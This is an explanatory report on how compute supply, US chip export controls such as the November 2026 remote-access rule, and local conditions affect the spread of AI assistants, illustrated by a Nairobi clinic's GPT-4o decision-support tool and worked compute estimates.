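# How compute, chip controls and regulation shape the spread of capable AI assistants

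## What capable assistants are and what they need in order to spread

A capable AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out multi-step tasks for a user. Diffusion, the spread of such systems among people and institutions, depends on more than the quality of the software. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to build and run an assistant. Governments decide whether the chips, the software or the finished service may cross their borders. Users must also want the assistant and be able to pay for it.

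Most of the world gets its assistants from abroad. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such models at about 90 per cent. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since extended its controls to the models themselves. A hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Chile that adopts a leading assistant therefore depends on foreign companies and foreign law.

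### A clinic in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers provide the care after three years of study and a year as supervised interns. Since February 2024 Penda has offered them a tool called AI Consult. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2025 version works. When an officer finishes typing in a field of the electronic record, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a model from the US company OpenAI, along with instructions and a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines. The reply appears as a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer may open or ignore, and red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge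 before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) quoted an officer named Njeri, who credits the tool with a diagnosis in a child she would otherwise have sent home.

That advice could reach her screen only after much else was in place, starting with chips. *Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train or run models, and they measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Manufacturers make the chips, which then need a data centre with enough power. Developers use them for *training*, in which software adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model produces useful output. The weights are in effect a very large file, and anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users. Training happens before the model has any customers, but inference uses compute for every question. Penda's record system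 alone made more than 8,000 calls a day to the model during the 2025 study. A shortage of chips can therefore keep an assistant from users long after its developer has finished building it.

The developer also decides whether to release the model's weights. The weights of a *closed* model stay with the developer or with cloud companies it trusts. Customers use the model through an *API*, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers over the internet. Penda uses GPT-4o in this way. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The strongest commercial products are mostly closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and customers can download none of them, though Alibaba has published the weights of other models in the same Qwen family.

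The spread of assistants also depends on two sets of laws, those of the exporting country and those of the user's country. An *export control* is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or foreign persons. It can apply to people inside the exporting country, as a US order of June 2026 on two of Anthropic's models did by covering foreign nationals living in the United States. The user's country may also require approvals. For the 2025 study, Penda and OpenAI needed the approval of Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee, as well as a national research licence.

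The clinic itself has to meet the remaining conditions. Penda had kept its records in a cloud system since 2017, which many clinics in poorer countries could not do. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 88.9 per cent of people in the Global South have electricity but only 65.7 per cent use the internet. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues put the cost of the model at four US cents a patient, which excludes the record system, the engineers and the coaching of staff.

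Language can be a barrier even where people can afford an assistant and have internet access. On a general-knowledge test that Microsoft cites, an early-2023 model scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89 and 80 per cent. Uptake in Japan has since accelerated. Microsoft, which sells these products, attributes much of the acceleration to better Japanese, but also notes that new national policies took effect over the same period.

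Speed mattered more at Penda than a little extra ability. The clinics favored a fast model over slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because advice is awkward to act on once the officer has explained the treatment to the patient. Even so, when Penda's staff shadowed officers, they found that replies came too late, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average wait under three seconds.

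### Access, use and reliance

People have *access* to an assistant when a working version is lawful, affordable and available to them. They *use* it when they give it questions or tasks, and *rely* on it when its output shapes a real decision. Penda's records show that access, use and reliance can differ widely within one organisation.

The first version of AI Consult ran only when an officer clicked a button. Every officer had access, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda made the check automatic in the second version, but officers were still slow to rely on it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, and it ran the model silently for officers without the tool to calculate the same share for them. After a month, the share was only slightly lower among officers who saw the warnings. Korom and colleagues report that the gap widened once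 Penda introduced coaching, peer champions and individual scores.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They asked experts to review 1,000 red warnings and how the officers responded. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered 91.8 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but only 28.4 per cent of the officers' responses justified. At most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses were refusals, so in at least 484 the officers had followed some or all of the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study of the same tool, found that officers took up harmful and beneficial suggestions at unequal rates, which is a concern because more reliance is desirable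 only when users can tell good advice from bad.

Relying on an assistant does not guarantee a benefit either. In the 2025 study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, which measured whether patients got better, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. This more or less rules out a large benefit, but there may be a small one or none.

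Counts of users give little indication of how many decisions have passed from people to AI assistants, and a list of countries where a product is on sale gives even less. Microsoft estimates that 17.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in early 2026. The estimate is based on data that its own software collects, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. It counts a person who asked one idle question the same as a person who consults an assistant all day, and it does not count a Penda patient whose diagnosis an assistant has checked. If a single ministry settled benefit claims by relying on an assistant's answers, the figure would hardly change, although everyone who claims would be affected.

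### How a model reaches a foreign user

A foreign user can call a service that runs abroad, download a model's weights and run them locally, or use a service that a provider hosts in the user's own country. A control can block one of these routes without affecting another.

| Gate | Service from abroad | Weights run locally | Service hosted in the user's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on chips | Bites only if the provider itself runs short | Stops users who cannot get hardware | Stops or delays the data centre |
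| Export control on weights | No effect, as the weights stay put | Works before publication, hardly afterwards | Stops the transfer |
| Order against foreign access to a running model | Stops the service at once | No effect on copies already downloaded | Depends on whether the order reaches the operator |
| Developer's refusal | Stops the service | Affects later versions only | Stops it, subject to contract |
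| Local product rules | Stop lawful sale | Apply, though officials may not see the use | Stop it, and officials can inspect the site |
| Loss of the international connection | Stops the service | No effect after the download | Little effect if the whole system runs inside the country |

A service hosted abroad is the easiest route to start on, because the clinic needs no special hardware and only text crosses the border, but it is also the easiest to cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that US export doctrine had not generally treated foreign remote access to American software services as an export, which left this route open while Washington was restricting chips. The June 2026 order showed how quickly that could change. Penda has some protection because it designed AI Consult to work with any model. However, it set the level at which warnings appear by adjusting its instructions to GPT-4o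 and testing them with its own staff, and it would have to repeat much of that work for a new model.

Users who run a model's weights locally don't need a provider's continued permission, but they do need enough hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of data-centre chips. Smaller open models need far less memory but can do less. Downloaded weights are hard to take back, which appeals to governments that fear being cut off, but Moonshot could withhold its next model and Beijing could forbid its release. Choosing an open model may also mean accepting less capability. In a joint British and American government test on a simulated corporate network, where a full break-in took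 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows those models' maximum ability rather than what ordinary customers get.

Hosting inside the country suits users who must keep data at home, such as hospitals and ministries. The operator need not be the developer. Anthropic, for example, sells its Fable 5.2 model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own API, and in principle any of these companies could run such a model in a local data centre. But the chips and model weights would have to be imported, and an American operator abroad is still subject to American law, so Kenya would have less control over a data centre in Nairobi than its location suggests.

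### What the best assistants can do in late 2026

AI Consult comments on a record and leaves every action to the officer. The leading assistants now also work as *agents*, using software tools over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is reporting on its own work, and the results vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing code for inference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which judgement remains the weak spot. According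 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage in real work. He may be right about how much agents can do now, but OpenAI's own success rates on real tasks still at least doubled in seven months.

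Governments have paid most attention to hacking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

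AI models that can find software flaws help both attackers and defenders, so developers restrict who can use them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. A country can therefore face attackers who have frontier models while its own defenders wait for permission to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. They also acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so the danger of losing access lies mostly in the future.

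## How computing power limits who can build and run assistants

A government that does not want to wait for a foreign developer's permission could try to train its own frontier model, but very few can afford the compute. Running a finished model costs far less at first, though the cost rises with every user and task, and agents have made it rise quickly.

### Training a frontier model

A training run costs the same whether the finished model attracts a thousand users or a billion, and the developer needs all the chips at once. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced xAI's Grok 4. Developers of closed models publish little about their training, so newer models may well have taken more. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

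The Korean model A.X K1 gives an idea of what a well-funded national effort can manage. It appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the model on at most 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips in about 73 days. It has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are *active*, meaning they are used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. With 10 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or one 250th of the computation used to train Grok 4.

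Developers pay for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025, and about $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that budgets for today's frontier and takes two years to reach it would find that the frontier then costs 4 to 12 times as much.

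Developers can spend much less if they don't try to build a frontier model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. The example suggests that good data can replace a good deal of compute, though these benchmarks leave out much of the work people want done.

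Large single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and they have been growing quickly. Analysts measure their computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A later record holder, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 700,000, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

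### Who has the chips

In mid-2025 the United States had 74.5 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters, China had 14.1 per cent and the European Union came third with 4.8 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at about 90 per cent, a figure they took from CNAS. CNAS did not measure that share itself. The database for its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes both countries, and a footnote leads to Epoch AI's count.

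Those shares add up to 88.6 per cent, so CNAS rounded fairly. But the count covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. It included about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China and less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips. Epoch AI warns that any country's share could be wrong by five percentage points or more, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

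A newer estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data instead of announced clusters. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses ownership data, measured in gigawatts, and gets a similar 11 per cent for China. About 80 per cent is therefore a safer figure than 90 per cent for the two countries' combined share of the chips, and the United States has about seven times as much as China. For building frontier models, however, 90 per cent may be too low. Poleg adds up the training compute of notable models by country and finds that the two account for nearly all of it.

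A company can control chips in another country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and some of it is outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A company in a country with no large cluster can therefore rent one elsewhere if it has the money and the owner's government allows it.

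### Serving ten million users

Suppose a country wants to run an existing model with 49 billion active parameters for 10 million people. Each person uses 20,000 tokens a day, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

- Each token takes 2 × 49 billion, or about 10¹¹, operations.
- The users need 10 million × 20,000, or 2 × 10¹¹, tokens a day.
- Total demand is therefore about 2 × 10²² operations a day.
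- An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 10 per cent of that peak, it delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ a day.
- The service needs about 1,150 H100s at average load.

At New Carlisle's cost and power per unit of computing capacity, that requires about $57 million of equipment and buildings and 1.8 megawatts of electricity. Many governments and a fair number of companies could afford this.

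The factor of two is the firmest assumption, because every active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains. It leaves out *attention*, the step in which the model relates each token to the text before it, which adds little computation for a short question but a lot for a long document. The 49 billion active parameters are plausible for a large open-weight model. The number of chips needed is proportional to the number of active parameters, so the service would need about 770 chips with A.X K1's 33 billion. The 20,000 tokens are slightly more than two requests of the kind Epoch AI treats as general use, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

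The 10 per cent figure is the hardest to estimate. A model processes a user's whole question in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory again, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Providers reduce this idle time by answering many users in one batch, so that a single fetch serves them all.

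Epoch AI modelled how output changes as more users share a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. Output rose until about 870 users shared the rack. With requests of 25,000 tokens, it stopped rising at about 130 users. A small service, or one whose users are asleep, has too few requests to fill its batches, so it pays for chips it barely uses.

Large operators do much better than 10 per cent. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs and found that chips reached 65 per cent of their peak in the stages where arithmetic was the constraint. If a whole service ran at that rate, the ten million users would need only about 180 H100s. In the same study, a rack of newer chips produced about 400,000 output tokens a second from general requests. The example needs about 257,000, so one such rack might be enough. Better software can also raise the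 figure. The Decoder relays Nvidia's claim that one of its systems ran the DeepSeek-R1 model 2.7 times faster after six months of software work on the same hardware. For a new national service with older chips and uneven traffic, 10 per cent still seems a sensible planning figure.

Using average load also understates the number of chips needed, because people ask most of their questions at the same hours. If the busiest hour brings three times the average load, the service needs three times as many chips or has to make users wait. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak times and rewarded them for working at other times.

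| Change to the example | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,150 |
| 33 billion active parameters | 770 |
| 65 per cent of peak instead of 10 | 180 |
| Capacity for a busy hour at three times the average | 3,400 |
| Agents that use 100 times the tokens | 115,000 |
| Every user at the average of Meta's employees | 1.35 million |

Agents change the number of chips required far more than anything else. When an agent opens a file or runs a program, it adds the result to its context, then sends much the same text back to the model at the next turn. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, therefore stresses how well a provider stores and reuses the work it has already done on that text. A hundredfold increase in tokens raises the requirement to about 115,000 chips, more than the 100,000 that Colossus 1 had when it first took the record in September 2024. The cost rises to nearly $6 billion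 and the power to 180 megawatts.

Usage can exceed the example by much more than a factor of 100. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. That is about 23.5 million a day each, almost 1,200 times the figure in the example. Ten million people using tokens at that rate would need 1.35 million H100s, about four fifths of what OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025. Meta is an AI company with an unusual number of programmers, so few workforces will resemble it soon, but its usage shows how much people can consume when their employer pays.

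Agents also shift the balance between training and inference. Grok 4's training took as many operations as 70 years of the original chat service. The 1,150 chips would need more than 17 years to repeat that training, even if it kept them four times as busy as the chat service does. With agents, the service would use the same number of operations in about eight months. A country that can't train a frontier model can therefore run a good chat service fairly easily, but giving everyone an agent would cost it closer to what the leading developers spend.

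### Falling prices and rising demand

These costs would fall quickly if people kept using assistants of the same quality. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Those rates would offset the agents' hundredfold use of tokens in anywhere from eight months to just over two years. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the compute required may fall more slowly.

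A fixed job may need little compute. If Penda's clinics used 9,000 tokens for each of their 8,000 or so daily calls, the 49-billion-parameter model could answer them all with less than half of one H100's daily output, although holding its weights would probably take several chips. Once any affordable model can do this kind of work well, compute soon stops being the limit.

Total demand, however, has grown faster than the capacity to serve it. Google's count of the tokens it processes and an outside estimate for all providers have both grown about tenfold a year, while in May 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size at 3.4 times. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a higher figure from November, though it is still below the growth in demand. It finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because how well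 a chip serves users depends on more than its arithmetic speed.

Token counts make the gap look wider than it is. A customer who switches to a smaller model may use ten times the tokens without using ten times the compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how many have switched. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent chips alone could have served all the world's tokens at the end of 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6, if the requests were short or medium-length.

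Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage, since they show what buyers had to pay. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

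Compute becomes the limit again when users want the newest model, give it long tasks or all use it at once. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models in a shortage, while the largest models are used for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. Someone who wants help with a letter would hardly notice the change. It would be a bigger problem in cyber defence, where a model that matches last year's best at a tenth of the price is of little help if attackers have this year's best.

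### Power and memory

Developers with money and permission may still be unable to get enough electricity. AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A single chatbot query uses less electricity than running a microwave oven for ten seconds, so the difficulty is supplying very large loads at particular sites. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Some developers add their own supply. Meta's planned site in Louisiana, for example, involves three new turbines with a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. A country with little spare grid capacity could supply the chat service's 1.8 megawatts much more easily than the agents' 180 megawatts.

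Memory limits AI chips more than computing speed does. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor, because they have to keep fetching the model's weights. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured two decades of Nvidia's chips and found that computing speed at 16 bits doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Memory has recently begun to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is now growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for their computing power.

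Manufacturers still cannot make enough AI chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain in May 2026. Processors carry a different risk because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading ones.

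The shortage of compute favours customers who can commit billions years in advance. The five American companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 to 71 per cent between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* attributes the shortage mostly to memory and suggests that even a single rack is hard to buy. The 1,150 chips in the example would fill about sixteen racks of 72, and a health ministry that orders them may have every licence it needs and still wait behind Microsoft and Google for delivery.

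## How chip export controls work and what they have achieved

Whether that health ministry needs a licence depends on which chips it orders, where it will install them and who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets these conditions and has rewritten them repeatedly since October 2022. The *foreign direct product rule* extends the controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology, such as the leading processors TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never pass through the United States.

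### How the rules sort chips and buyers

BIS rates a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit operations, because the chip performs half as many per second.

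The main control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power.

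A controlled chip needs a licence only for some destinations. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 include other countries that BIS associates with risks to national security or the spread of missiles. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS normally refuses licences for D:5 countries and Macau (a *presumption of denial*) and normally grants them for most other countries in these groups, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia (a *presumption of approval*). Kenya is in none of the three groups.

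Whether a chip needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since 2023, a controlled chip has needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore faces the same restriction as Alibaba. BIS issued further guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries in June 2026. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which makes suppliers apply for a licence to sell to that company in any country, and it can restrict particular uses, such as supercomputers.

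### From the first threshold to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips, kept their computing speed and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later, which brought both chips under the export controls.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15 per cent of the H100's, but TPP does not measure memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but quite a good one for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed.

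The US government has changed its policy on such sales several times. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July and in August agreed with Nvidia to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Even so, Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market by November 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

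The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control chips worldwide by dividing countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, that could import chips without individual licences. For most other countries, BIS would have presumed approval up to a cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. China and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Large cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

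Industry and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place for the next eighteen months but had no effect, and companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a BIS opinion from 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

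BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 19 November and the comment deadline is 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted customers, meaning companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS adds up the power at one site or across linked sites that operate as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Holland & Knight's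 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a licence may also be needed when the data centre's direct customer is not Chinese but is training a model for a Chinese company.

Under the rule, suppliers have to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

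The control also applies after delivery, so an operator that bought chips for local hospitals needs authorisation if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to operators that apply and do not receive one. The rule exempts computing power that customers use only to recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

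A separate provision requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are likely to be diverted to China. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the data-centre control has no such exemption for American operators.

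The United Arab Emirates keeps the favourable terms that BIS granted in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, with a presumption of approval. Shipments that involve only approved companies do not need one. The data-centre control also applies in the Emirates.

| Purchase | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the data centre's customers? |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan operator buys H100s for Kenyan customers | No | No |
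| The Kenyan operator rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian operator buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes | No |
| An American operator installs H100s in Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No, with monthly reports | No |
| The American operator rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | No, with monthly reports | Yes |

The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the country tiers and the control on model weights are gone, while the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains.

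Parts of the new rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority it now claims. BIS also asserts that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court accepted them, some of Southeast Asia's rental business since 2023 would become unlawful retroactively.

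### What 12 million TPP buys

The new limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. But that allowance covered a buyer's total imports, while the new limit covers only what a data centre provides to restricted customers.

Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a national chat service, 758 H100s could serve about 6.6 million people at average load, or about 40 million if the operator kept the chips as busy as in the best test runs. If people used agents that consumed 100 times as many tokens, the same chips would serve between 66,000 and 400,000 people. A Chinese company can therefore offer a decent chat service to Southeast Asia from one unlicensed site, but it would soon need a licence to offer agents there.

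The limit is more severe for training. SK Telecom's consortium would have needed about five months to train A.X K1 on 758 such chips, roughly twice as long as the training actually took. Repeating Grok 4's training on the same chips would take more than 50 years at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit throughput.

Since the count applies to each data centre or linked group, a customer could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve users in several countries, but it would do little for a large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange results constantly.

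### How much gets through

Smuggling is hard to measure because the participants hide it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that it shows little more than that smuggling was substantial.

The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. If the allegations hold up, that value is a rough lower limit on the amount smuggled. The number of cases also depends on how hard the authorities look, so a rise in cases need not mean a rise in smuggling.

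The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At the New Carlisle data centre's full cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that hardware would equal about 92,000 H100s, or 120 times the new threshold.

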